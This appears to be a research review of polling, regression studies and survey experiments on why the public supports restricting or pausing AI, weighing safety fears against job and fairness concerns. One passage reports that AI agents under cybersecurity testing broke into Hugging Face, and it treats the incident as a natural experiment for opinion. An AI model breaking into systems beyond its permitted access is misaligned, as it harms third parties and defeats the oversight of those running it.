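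Tougher rules are also popular. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in August 2026, 59% wanted AI strictly regulated because of its potential risks, while 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77% of voters in a May Fox News poll thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Among Quinnipiac's respondents, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Quinnipiac's question is one of the few that mention a drawback, but people who already think AI is moving too fast would not consider slower development a drawback.

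Many of these questions give safety as the reason for the policy. Quinnipiac's option was to stop "until their safety can be evaluated". Anthropic's item, which 27% picked, was slowing development for safety. Rutgers offered strict regulation because of potential risks. A truck driver who wants AI stopped because it will take his job has to choose either an answer that gives a reason other than his own or one that understates what he wants. We should not conclude from these results that safety drives support for restriction. To compare the two motives fairly, a pollster would have to offer some respondents a pause until the companies agree to share the gains, and others a pause until the systems are safe.

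### Which sponsors have a stake

Anthropic sells AI and has published proposals for independent safety testing and for government power to block dangerous systems. It may welcome the finding that more people chose legal liability (47%) than chose slowing down. It also reported unfavorable results, including that 15% of people trust AI companies.

Other sponsors favor restrictions. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, has campaigned for a pause since 2023. In its own survey (Future of Life Institute, 2025), nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which argues for regulation, sponsored *AI Toplines* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, and has also polled on data centers.

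The Future of Life Institute's poll results are broadly in line with those from universities and news organizations. In a poll by Quinnipiac, which has no obvious stake in the issue, 77% of respondents chose either a stop or a slowdown. Sponsors probably have more influence over which questions get asked than over the answers. Groups that worry about catastrophe ask about pauses until AI is safe, so we know a good deal about support for those pauses but little about support for pauses on any other ground.

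### Young adults as a test

In May 2026, adults under 30 were the age group most worried about their own jobs but the least likely to say that AI was moving too fast. This is rough evidence against the idea that fear for one's own job makes people want AI slowed.

| | Under 30 | All adults |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about AI replacing jobs they or their families rely on (YouGov) | 60% | 51% |
| AI is moving too fast (YouGov) | 64% | 71% |
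| AI is likely to create gains that benefit everyone (YouGov) | 45% | 36% |
| AI will decrease the number of jobs in the U.S. (CBS News) | 57% | 65% |
| AI companies want more power for themselves (CBS News) | 71% | 78% |

Young adults were more hopeful than older adults about the number of jobs in the country, the sharing of gains and the motives of AI companies, and less bothered by the pace of AI. Among people aged 65 and over, 79% said that AI was moving too fast. Views about speed seem to go together with views about the country and about fairness, but not with personal job fear. This would fit the older finding that sociotropic concern (concern for the country as a whole) explains political opinions better than self-interest does.

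But this comparison is between age groups, and it could hide a large effect of personal job fear within each group. Suppose that at every age, people who worry about their jobs are 20 percentage points more likely to say that AI is moving too fast, but that young people are less bothered by speed for some unrelated reason, such as being used to new technology. If 60% of young adults worry about their jobs, and 72% of these and 52% of the rest say "too fast", the average is 64%, as YouGov found. If 40% of older people worry about jobs, and 91% of these and 71% of the rest say "too fast", the average is 79%, which also matches YouGov's result.

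More seriously, the pattern did not hold up. Ortutay and Sanders reported that in AP-NORC's September poll, people under 30 were more concerned about the speed of AI than people aged 60 or older. In October, ABC News found that 65% of adults under 30 considered AI bad for society, compared with 53% of people aged 40 and over.

Young adults may have changed their minds over the summer. Gallup (2026) describes a cooling toward AI this year, including on its effect on jobs, that was especially strong among the young. Alternatively, the pollsters may have reached different young adults, since YouGov conducted both of the May polls with its panel of volunteers, while AP-NORC and Ipsos recruit their panels at random. Some evidence supports this second explanation, because young people were already gloomy before May. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released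 in March, Generation Z was the most pessimistic generation about jobs, and 70% of all adults expected AI to cut jobs. The CBS figures for people under 30 also rest on about 415 respondents, which gives a margin of error of about 6 points by the pollster's formula. The age pattern is at best weak evidence against personal job fear as a cause.

In AP-NORC's September poll, Labow found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, although similar shares of both wanted to protect workers and to keep AI under human control. Fear of job loss can't explain this 22-point gap, because the parties hardly differ on it. They do differ on inequality, by 30 points in ABC's poll, and on extinction, where 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans see a high risk. Either belief might explain the gap. It might also exist because President Trump, a Republican, opposes a slowdown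 and has called warnings about AI a hoax, which gives his supporters a reason to play down both the risks of AI and the speed of its development.

### A common worry that few people rank high

Few voters treat AI as one of the country's main problems. Jain reports that just 6% of voters in The Argument's poll named it as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI would probably drive humanity extinct but left it off their list. They made up more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues by importance. Five-country polling by Trippenbach and colleagues shows that Americans are not unusual in giving AI low priority.

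Some people surely don't mean what they tell pollsters about extinction, but others may believe it and think voting can't do anything about it. Theusch, the truck driver, told Ortutay and Sanders, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

Issue rankings probably also understate the political weight of distributive complaints about AI. A bookkeeper who fears being replaced by AI may name jobs or the cost of living as a top issue, and a pollster will not count this as concern about AI. Someone who fears a machine takeover has no issue to name except AI. AI's low salience is therefore a bigger problem for a campaign based on safety than for one based on jobs. A jobs campaign has a different problem, because people who care about jobs in general may be satisfied with job programs that do not restrict AI.

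### Concern over time, and the break-in at Hugging Face

General unease about AI has hardly changed since 2023. Pew Research Center regularly asks people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, then stayed between 50% and 52% through June 2026. But people became more pessimistic about jobs, with the share expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs rising from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026.

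Other measures have risen, mostly by modest amounts. Lange and Rozen report that 73% were worried about the increased use of AI in June 2026, up from 68% in 2023. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 74% thought in March that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025. Anger rose the most. Rutgers found that the share of Americans who are angry about AI grew from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. People are usually angry at somebody, so anger may be closer to a sense of unfairness than worry is, although people can also be angry at a company for being reckless.

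In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Pollsters can treat this safety failure as something like a natural experiment, because it should have raised concern about safety without changing people's views on how the gains from AI will be divided. If support for restricting AI then rose, concern about safety would be the likely reason.

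Polls disagree on how much public opinion of AI had shifted by September. That month, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. The title of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), from the same month, suggests a marked shift. By then, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Both results may be right, since a person can decide that AI is dangerous to the world and still find it useful for writing emails.

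Comparing results from different pollsters is misleading here. YouGov found in May that 71% thought AI was developing too fast, and AP-NORC found 64% in September. The two pollsters used different panels, so the lower figure doesn't show that the break-in reassured people. Chance alone can also produce sizable differences. When two polls each have a margin of error of just under 3 points, the difference between them has a margin of about 4.

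Even if the same pollster had asked the same question and found a clear rise, something other than the break-in could have caused it. Leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown in September, the president rejected the idea, and data centers became an issue in the midterm campaigns. Opinion in several polls was already getting worse before July. To isolate the effect of the break-in, a researcher would need a survey that was under way when the news came out, and could then compare people interviewed just before with people interviewed just after. A better method would be to tell a randomly chosen half of the respondents about the break-in, provided that enough of them had not already heard about it.

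## Statistical models: which beliefs go with support for restriction

Young and older adults differ in many ways besides their fear of losing their jobs. Regression is the usual way to deal with this problem. An analyst writes each person's support for a policy as a weighted sum of their other answers, such as

Support = a + b₁ × Risk + b₂ × Trust + b₃ × Age + error

and a computer finds the weights, or coefficients, that bring the predictions as close as possible to the actual answers. Here b₁ is the predicted difference in support between two people who are one unit apart in perceived risk but have the same age and the same trust in AI companies.

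Because surveys use different scales, analysts often measure every variable in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the average. If the standardized coefficient on perceived risk is 0.5, people who are one standard deviation higher in perceived risk tend to be half a standard deviation higher in support, other things equal. R² is the share of the variation in support that the model accounts for.

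A regression coefficient measures only correlation, but a complaint that produces a lot of support for restriction should normally correlate with that support in a regression.

### Risk, trust and bans in the United States

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to studying restriction itself. It uses a supplement to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which 1,099 American adults answered between May and July 2023. One outcome was support for slowing AI development through public campaigns and government regulation. The other was support for bans on AI smarter than humans, on data centers large enough to train it, and on sentient AI.

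Their measure of perceived risk averages agreement with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm the respondent personally, people in the United States, and future generations. Their measure of trust in AI companies combines general trust with two specific beliefs, that AI's creators put safety over profits and that they can control all current and future versions of it.

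The table gives the standardized coefficients before and after the researchers added perceived risk to the model.

| Predictor | Slowing AI, without risk | Slowing AI, with risk | Bans, without risk | Bans, with risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | – | 0.49 | – | 0.59 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
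| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| R² | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.46 |

Perceived risk was by far the strongest predictor of support. People who scored 1.6 points higher on the seven-point risk scale scored about 0.8 points higher on support for slowing AI. Age, gender, education and other background characteristics alone accounted for only 6% to 8% of the variation in support. Income had no clear relationship with support for slowing AI, and people with higher incomes were slightly more in favor of bans. If feeling left behind were a major source of support, one might expect people with lower incomes to be more supportive.

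Trust in companies is the nearest thing in this study to a measure of elite capture, and its coefficients shrink a great deal once the model includes perceived risk. For slowing AI, the coefficient goes from −0.27 to −0.14. Two explanations fit the regression equally well. Distrust of the companies may lead people to see AI as dangerous and therefore want it restricted, which is the explanation Bullock and colleagues lean toward. In that case −0.27 is the better estimate of how much trust matters, because −0.14 leaves out the part that works through fear. But people may instead distrust the companies because they already think AI is dangerous, in which case −0.27 wrongly attributes the effect of fear to trust.

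The association between trust in government and support for slowing AI changes direction when other kinds of trust are controlled for. On a single question about trust in government, people who trusted it more were less supportive of slowing AI (a correlation of −0.28). But they also tended to trust AI companies, and people who trust the companies tend to oppose a slowdown. Among people with the same trust in companies and in AI technology, those who trusted government more were slightly more supportive (a coefficient of 0.09). This is some evidence against the theory that people support restriction because they doubt the government would pay compensation. The evidence isn't strong, because the survey asked about governments' role in AI, not about their promises to pay.

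### "AI requires regulation" in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg ran a similar regression on how strongly respondents agreed that AI requires regulation. They measured agreement on a seven-point scale in December 2025 in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They planned their main tests in advance but not this regression, so its results are more tentative.

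People who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity scored 0.63 points higher than people who saw it as more of an opportunity. But those who chose the midpoint, "neither an opportunity nor a risk", scored lowest, perhaps because people without strong views pick middling answers to every question.

Old age, education and income were about as strongly associated with support for regulation as perceived risk was. High earners scored 0.62 points higher on support than low earners, so support was again not highest among the people with the least money. The model explained 15% of the variation in support.

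Occupation had no significant relationship with support. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that concern about job loss is widely shared rather than concentrated in particular groups. They may be right, but their occupational groups are broad. A translator and a surgeon would both count as professionals, although AI threatens the translator's job much more. The regression also holds perceived risk constant. If having a threatened job makes people see AI as a risk, and so want it regulated, that effect will appear in the coefficient for perceived risk rather than the one for occupation.

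### What the conjoint can and cannot show

In the same survey's conjoint, the 12-point advantage of a safety aim was much larger than the other effects. The choice between government authorities and technology firms as the rule-makers moved support by only about 3 points, as did the choice between national and international rules. The advantage of safety varied widely by country:

| Country | Advantage of safety over innovation (percentage points) |
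|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22 |
| Germany | 21 |
| United States | 17 |
| South Africa | 14 |
| Brazil | 9 |
| India | 3 |
| China | 1 |

The results for India and China fell just short of statistical significance.

People chose between safety and innovation. No proposal included protecting jobs, sharing profits or limiting the power of companies, so people whose main complaint was inequality had no way to express it. The results therefore don't show that safety matters more to people than fairness does.

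Some respondents may have chosen "safety" to protect jobs. Before the proposals about AI in the workplace, everyone read that AI could "replace many jobs and disrupt labor markets", then chose between technological innovation and "people's safety against AI harms". Safety's advantage was 12 points in the workplace, 12 in policing and 14 in warfare. People may prefer safety whatever the danger, or they may have taken "AI harms" to mean whichever harm the survey had just described.

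The question of who should write the rules bears more directly on elite capture. People who fear that AI companies will have too much power should not want those companies to regulate themselves. Yet respondents had no clear preference between governments and firms to regulate AI in the workplace, where firms have the most obvious interest in replacing people. In Brazil, they slightly preferred firms overall. This suggests that fear of corporate power did not strongly influence their choices, although some people may fear governments just as much. Respondents in most of these countries trusted technology companies more than their government.

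A comparison by social position suggests the same conclusion. Lundgren and Tallberg compared an elite group, with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, with people who had none of these. The elite group's preference for government over firms was 9 points stronger, and its preference for safety over innovation was 9 points weaker. If resentment of technology firms were strongest among people with the least, they should have preferred government control more strongly than the elite group did.

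### The apparent clash over trust in companies

In the American survey, people who trusted AI companies were less supportive of restriction. In the seven-country survey, trust in technology firms had a slightly positive but statistically insignificant relationship with support for regulation in the main regression. The positive relationship was significant in an alternative version that only distinguished people who agreed from everyone else.

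Part of this conflict comes from comparing models with different controls. Lundgren and Tallberg controlled for perceived risk. When Bullock and colleagues did the same, the coefficient on trust in companies fell to about zero for support for bans, so only their result for slowing AI still conflicts with the seven-country result.

The controls can't explain everything, because the raw correlations differ too.

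| Correlation with | Slowing AI (AIMS) | Bans (AIMS) | "AI requires regulation" (seven countries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Trust in companies | −0.41 | −0.26 | 0.04 |

The two surveys' results probably differ mainly because they asked about different policies. Someone who admires AI companies can easily agree that AI needs regulation, as they might for aviation or medicine, yet oppose a ban on AI smarter than humans. The correlation between trust and perceived risk was almost the same in both surveys (−0.39 and −0.37), which suggests that the trust questions measured something similar and that the difference lies in the policy questions.

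But the countries also differ, and opinion may have changed between 2023 and 2025. Chinese respondents were the most optimistic about AI and the most supportive of regulating it, which weakens the correlation between risk and support when all seven countries are pooled. The negative relationship does not appear in every American survey either. The review *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* describes an earlier American survey by Zhang and Dafoe in which trust in those developing AI did not predict support for developing it.

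Whether other predictors are related to support also depends on the question and the country. Political ideology had no clear relationship with support in the seven-country regression, but *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), an analysis of a 2023 German survey, found that support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought existing policy was adequate.

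### People who expect AI to take jobs

Few regressions include a direct measure of expected job loss. For *Survey evidence on public support for AI safety oversight*, Vesely and Kim (2024) asked 1,434 people in Spain and 1,430 in Germany what percentage of workers in their own occupation AI would replace within ten years. Those who expected more replacement were slightly less supportive of "much stricter" oversight of the safety of commercial AI research (standardized coefficients of −0.11 in Germany and −0.07 in Spain, the latter only marginally significant). People's expectations for their own economic well-being had no clear relationship with support.

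This finding fits poorly with the idea that workers want AI restricted to save their own jobs. Vesely and Kim suggest that such workers may prefer laws that deal with job loss directly, or may think that safety rules would speed up AI's adoption by making people trust it more. Another possibility is that the question also measured enthusiasm for AI. An accountant who thinks AI will soon do half of all accounting has a high opinion of AI and may expect to profit from it. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* found something similar in Western Europe, where people in occupations more exposed to AI were less supportive of redistribution. Its explanation is that workers may gain more from using AI than they lose from competing with it.

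Whether people expect AI to harm them may matter more than how many jobs they expect it to replace. In the seven-country conjoint study, people who expected AI at work to harm them preferred safety over innovation more strongly than people who expected to benefit.

Beliefs about the economy as a whole have a clearer link with restrictive policies. In November 2023, Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro, R. Michael Alvarez and two colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about what AI would do to wages, hiring, prices and the quality of products. They then used latent class analysis, a method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers. Magistro (2026), in *Mapping the Mindsets*, describes the four groups:

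- Complementers think that AI will help workers do their jobs.
- Substituters think that AI will replace workers.
- Skeptics doubt that AI will have the effects people promise.
- Uncertains do not know what to expect.

The Russell Sage Foundation, which is funding a follow-up, instead describes the Skeptics as people without decisive views, so the last two groups may not be clearly distinct.

Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, reports that substituters were significantly more likely to support automation taxes, heavy regulation of AI and restrictions on immigration, while optimists about AI preferred to help workers adapt, for example through retraining. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, the paper's preprint, describes this in its abstract as a choice between policies that delay job loss and those that help workers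 adjust to it.

This is the best correlational evidence that a distributive belief goes with support for something like restriction. The belief is about effects on society as a whole rather than on the respondent personally, which fits the older research on trade. But an automation tax falls on businesses that use AI and may not slow the development of more capable systems. People can also expect job losses without thinking them unfair.

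The finding on immigration is another reason for caution. Substituters may reason that if AI leaves fewer jobs, the country has less room for immigrants. Or they may want to protect jobs from all competition. In that case, both their views on AI and their policy preferences come from this broader outlook, and persuading them that AI will not replace workers might do little to change those preferences.

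### Is "perceived risk" the same as safety concern?

The risk questions can capture distributive complaints as well as safety concerns, so their large coefficients don't show that safety concerns are more strongly associated with support for restriction. Lundgren and Tallberg asked only whether AI was an opportunity or a risk "to human society", and respondents could count mass unemployment as such a risk. The risk scale in *Beyond Killer Robots* includes job displacement.

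The AIMS scale is better because it has an item on extinction and none on jobs or inequality. Bullock and colleagues consider it mostly a measure of safety. Still, a truck driver who expects to lose his job to AI can truthfully agree that it may be harmful to him personally. Respondents also agreed more readily that AI would do unspecified harm than that it would cause extinction. On the seven-point scale, average agreement was 4.9 for harm to people in the United States and 5.1 for harm to future generations, but 3.9, just below the midpoint, for extinction. The coefficient of 0.59 for bans could therefore reflect fear of extinction, fear of unemployment or both.

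Even when a survey asks about each complaint separately, the answers may not distinguish them, because people who worry about one thing tend to worry about others. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 400 American voters and 120 AI experts to rate 18 risks. Voters who thought socioeconomic harms were likely also tended to expect a few companies to monopolize AI, and those who thought a financial meltdown was likely tended to expect catastrophes such as the collapse of civilization. Experts treated these risks as more independent of one another.

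### Fear as a cause, a symptom or a habit of answering

The causation could also run backward, from wanting AI stopped to calling it dangerous, and Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that their data could not test this. Or a third factor may produce both the fear and the policy preference. According to *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, an analysis by the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, workers who do not use AI are 31 percentage points more likely than those who do to call it a threat to jobs. Using AI may calm people, or fearful people may avoid it. Either way, a regression that leaves out AI use could attribute an effect of unfamiliarity to fear of job loss. General discomfort with technology poses a similar problem. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, describe earlier research in which a measure of "techno-skepticism" strongly predicted attitudes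 to the use of AI. That measure combined a complaint about who benefits, that new technologies are more about profits than about improving lives, with a statement of general discomfort, "I feel uncomfortable about new technologies".

Some of the correlation may come from people who agree with almost any statement, because they will score high on both risk and support. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that in the same AIMS survey, 71% supported government regulation to slow AI, while 49% said AI development was too fast. At least 22% of respondents therefore supported slowing AI without saying that its development was too fast. The slowdown scale included one statement opposing regulation, which partly cancels this tendency to agree. The scale for bans had no such statement, which may be one reason its coefficient on risk was larger.

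Perceived risk may still affect support for restriction. But in experiments by Coppock and Green, changing one attitude barely changed related ones, which suggests that the causal effect could be much smaller than the correlation of 0.6.

### What a better model would measure

A model that could compare the complaints would need a separate measure of each. Respondents could rate statements such as these:

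| Belief | Possible statement |
|---|---|
| Personal job loss | AI will probably cost me my job. |
| Losses to workers in general | AI will put many people out of work, whatever happens to me. |
| Inequality | Most of the money from AI will go to people who are already rich. |
| Elite capture | A few AI companies will have too much power over everyone else. |
| Unfairness | The people who lose from AI will not deserve it, and nobody asked for their consent. |
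| Misuse | Criminals or terrorists will use AI to kill many people. |
| Loss of control | AI systems will escape human control and cause a catastrophe. |

A survey would need to measure each belief with several statements, and with roughly the same number for each, because random error in the answers weakens correlations. Suppose beliefs about inequality and danger each have a true correlation of 0.40 with support for a pause. If a researcher measures danger with a scale as reliable as the AIMS risk scale (0.88) and inequality with one question whose reliability is 0.5, the correlations will be about 0.38 for danger and 0.28 for inequality, and danger will look more important only because the survey measured it more reliably.

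The sample would also have to be large. If two beliefs correlate at 0.8, estimating each one's effect with the same precision takes about 2.8 times as many respondents as it would if they were uncorrelated.

The survey should ask about support for a slowdown, a pause and a ban without giving a reason for any of them. It should ask separately about taxing the gains from AI, to show whether expecting an unequal split of those gains goes with support for restriction or only for redistribution. Vesely and Kim also recommend measuring people's general preferences for fairness, which would help distinguish those who mind an unequal split from those who merely expect one.

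Interviewing the same people repeatedly would help establish the direction of causation. Reverse causation would be less plausible if people who became more worried about inequality in the spring became more supportive of a pause by the autumn, while early support for a pause did not predict later worry about inequality. Magistro's follow-up will survey 2,000 people in each of four waves over 18 months, but it is about AI's economic effects, so it may not show how beliefs about those effects compare with fear of catastrophe. A news event between two waves, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, could still change several beliefs at once.

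## Experiments on job loss

In survey experiments run since the late 2010s, several teams have told a random subset of respondents that machines or AI will take jobs. This design can rule out the possibility that something else makes people both fear for jobs and want AI restricted, which even a survey that follows the same people over time cannot do.

News about job loss raises support for restricting AI only if it makes people more worried and the worry changes what they want. If the news raises the share of worried people by 5 percentage points, and half of the newly worried come to support limits on AI, support rises by only 2.5 points, which most surveys are too small to detect. When an experiment finds no effect on policy views, it may be because fear of job loss doesn't matter, because the news worried hardly anyone, or because the survey didn't include the policy that worried people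 wanted.

### Robots and factory closures

Baobao Zhang, a political scientist then at MIT, tested whether Americans would change their minds about trade and immigration if they learned how many jobs automation threatens. Their views did not change in any of three studies, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). People who saw evidence that automation was by far the bigger threat to jobs still opposed trade and immigration. They also did not become more supportive of policies to prepare workers for future disruption, according to a quotation from Zhang in Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019).

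According to the literature review in *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024), Zhang described the risk from automation in general to some people and the risk to particular jobs to others, which changed their factual beliefs but not their policy preferences. This is evidence against a simple link between expecting job losses and wanting the government to act. But neither trade barriers nor retraining would slow automation, so the results leave open whether people wanted to slow it.

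In *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, Di Tella and Rodrik (2020) compared automation with other causes of job loss. In mid-2018 they recruited 6,355 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, and kept 5,685 after dropping people who rushed or admitted to not paying attention. Respondents read a made-up newspaper article about a garment factory. In the control group's version, the factory was making some changes and nobody lost a job. In six other versions, it was about to close because of labor-saving technology, falling demand, mistakes by management, or outsourcing to a rich country, to a poor country, or to a poor country with bad working conditions. They then chose whether the government should do nothing, give the workers financial help, or restrict imports.

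Compared with the control group, the closures raised support for financial help by at most 10%, but raised support for import restrictions by 20% to 200%. The percentages for import restrictions make the change look larger than it was, because few people in the control group wanted restrictions. Changing the outsourcing destination from France to Cambodia added 6 percentage points, more than half of the control group's level, so that level must have been below 12%. The largest increase tripled support, and therefore added less than 24 points.

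Outsourcing increased support for import restrictions two to three times as much as technology or falling demand did. Yet some respondents wanted import restrictions even when new machinery had caused the closure. Di Tella and Rodrik conclude that people see import restrictions as a more suitable way to help displaced workers than giving them money. If so, some of these respondents might have chosen limits on the new machinery had the survey offered that option.

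In *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022) distinguish compensation from "protectionist" policies that prevent technological change. According to Haslberger and colleagues, Spanish respondents who received information about technological risks became more supportive of slowing technological change, but no more supportive of compensation. This is the clearest sign from before ChatGPT that warning people about technology can increase their support for slowing it.

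Gallego and colleagues found no demand for compensation, but another experiment found one. *Workers’ Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023), a column by the researchers that Naked Capitalism reposted, describes evidence that fear of automation leads workers to demand higher taxes and more redistribution. The workers also planned to join a union rather than learn new skills or change occupation. Because a union can bargain over which machines an employer installs, some of them may have wanted to limit technology in their own workplace, but they may equally have wanted better severance pay.

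### Why trade provokes a stronger reaction than technology

Di Tella and Rodrik's stories about job loss had different effects, even though a worker is equally unemployed whether the job went to a robot or to a factory in Cambodia. People evidently care about who or what caused the loss as well as its size.

One explanation, proposed by Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc in *Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects*, is that offshoring is politically potent because it benefits an identifiable group of outsiders, while automation does not. Another is that people blame foreigners for losses that machines caused, an argument that Haslberger and colleagues associate with Wu (2022), among others. Zhang's results suggest that correcting this mistake would not be enough to change people's views on trade. People may also mind automation less because they don't regard it as particularly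 unfair to workers.

AI seems to share some of this political weakness. According to *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), Borwein and colleagues (2024) found that promising to protect workers from automation and AI does not win candidates support in the way that promising to protect them from offshoring does. However, OpenAI and its chief executive are famous, while few people could name a company that makes industrial robots. This difference matters for Baccini and colleagues' argument because, if job loss becomes a political grievance when there is a visible winner, AI could provoke more opposition than earlier automation did.

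Di Tella and Rodrik's story about bad management was the only version that clearly raised demand for financial help to the workers, and it barely raised demand for import restrictions. Di Tella and Rodrik suggest that respondents did not want to reward the managers, since import restrictions help employers as well as employees. A limit on AI would not reward an employer who wants to replace staff with it, so blaming executives might increase support for limits on AI more than it did for import restrictions. The experiment did not offer respondents such a limit.

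### Forecasts and news about AI

In March 2024, Zhang and Anil Menon, of the University of California, Merced, tested whether people react more strongly to a threat that is closer in time, in an experiment described in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). They randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to one of three groups that read about job losses from "transformative AI" arriving in 2026, 2030 or 2060. In each text, experts predicted that AI could take over many kinds of work, including programming, legal work, teaching and nursing. Respondents then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, said how worried they were, and gave their views on a universal basic income, retraining and limits on automation.

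Shorter timelines generally did not make people more concerned about job loss or more supportive of any of these policies. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups, the forecasts raised concern about technological unemployment but had no effect on policy preferences. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss by itself. The researchers suggest that people may have found it more credible. Someone who reads in early 2024 that machines could replace nurses by 2026 may not believe it.

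This experiment is good evidence that forecasts of this kind do little to increase demand for limits on automation. It is weaker evidence that fear of job loss has no effect on that demand, because the forecasts raised fear only modestly. The sample was also probably too small to detect an increase in support of 2 or 3 points. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. On a yes-or-no question that splits opinion evenly, chance alone could then produce a gap of up to 5.6 points between the control group and any one of the other groups, or 4.6 points between the control group and the other three combined.

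Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, tested whether people react more to a threat to jobs like their own. Some respondents read how technology would affect people who do routine, repetitive work, and others read how it would affect white-collar workers whose jobs involve thinking. A placebo group read neither. Heinrich and Witko expected reading about these effects to increase support for regulation, especially among people who read about their own type of job.

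On average, people responded only modestly. But those who knew more about technology responded strongly to the texts about AI, and in the way that Heinrich and Witko had predicted. Perhaps people need to understand what AI can do before they take a warning about it seriously. The experiment did not assign that knowledge at random, though, so some other difference, such as education or occupation, may explain why knowledgeable people reacted more.

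Average effects can hide strong reactions like these. If a fifth of respondents become 15 points more supportive of regulation and the rest don't change, the average effect is only 3 points. If different groups move in opposite directions, it can even be zero. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) found such opposing movements in the United States and Germany, where most people saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to employment overall but only a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. Unlike the other experiments, theirs made people less worried about automation, by giving them scientific information. How this changed the policies people wanted depended on what they had previously believed about the future of work.

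### Using ChatGPT for work

Haslberger and colleagues tested the effect of using AI rather than reading a forecast about it. In July 2023, they had 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom do three office tasks: improve an email about a workplace dispute, judge which of two opposing texts was more persuasive, and answer questions about a difficult passage. They randomly assigned 504 participants to use ChatGPT and the other 537 to work without it. To encourage effort, they offered a bonus to the best 10% in each group.

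Haslberger and colleagues found that people who used ChatGPT were no more likely to think they would lose their jobs to technology, and that they came to like AI more. The researchers had predicted that using it would make people fear for their jobs and dislike AI. Users were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to say that AI would benefit them and that its advantages outweighed its drawbacks, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to say that the government should limit some uses of it.

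Participants also became significantly more supportive of government-funded skills training and placed themselves further to the left. There was weaker evidence that they became more supportive of unemployment benefits and guaranteed jobs. Haslberger and colleagues think that ChatGPT made people optimistic about themselves but concerned for others. If that is right, concern for others led them toward social programs and away from restrictions on AI. The study did not ask directly about losses to other workers, so this explanation remains a guess.

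People without a university degree did become more afraid of losing their jobs. Among those who used ChatGPT, 14% expected to lose their job because someone else was better with technology, compared with 6% in the control group. Yet using ChatGPT seems to have made people without degrees less supportive of government limits on AI, as it did graduates. If fear for one's own job were a strong cause of support for restriction, this group should have become more supportive. The evidence is only suggestive, because the groups were small and using ChatGPT also gave people reasons to like AI, which may have outweighed the fear. Someone who expects to lose out to a colleague with better computer skills may also want training more than a ban.

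All participants already had ChatGPT accounts, though 23% said they never used them. People who avoid AI entirely might have found the experience more alarming. ChatGPT was also much less capable in July 2023 than the systems that followed it.

### How workers come to fear AI

Using AI may affect whether people fear it. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research conference paper, reports a survey of 25,146 American workers in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. On average, workers estimated a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. The average estimate was 25% among those who used AI at work and 18% among those who did not.

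People who used AI more were more afraid of losing their jobs. Within the same broad occupation and demographic group, an extra ten hours of use a week was associated with a 3.2-point higher estimate of the chance of losing one's job. Workers with above-average fear were more likely to use AI for programming, mathematics or designing technology, which are often the core of a job. About a third of them used AI to help them write, compared with nearly half of the less fearful users.

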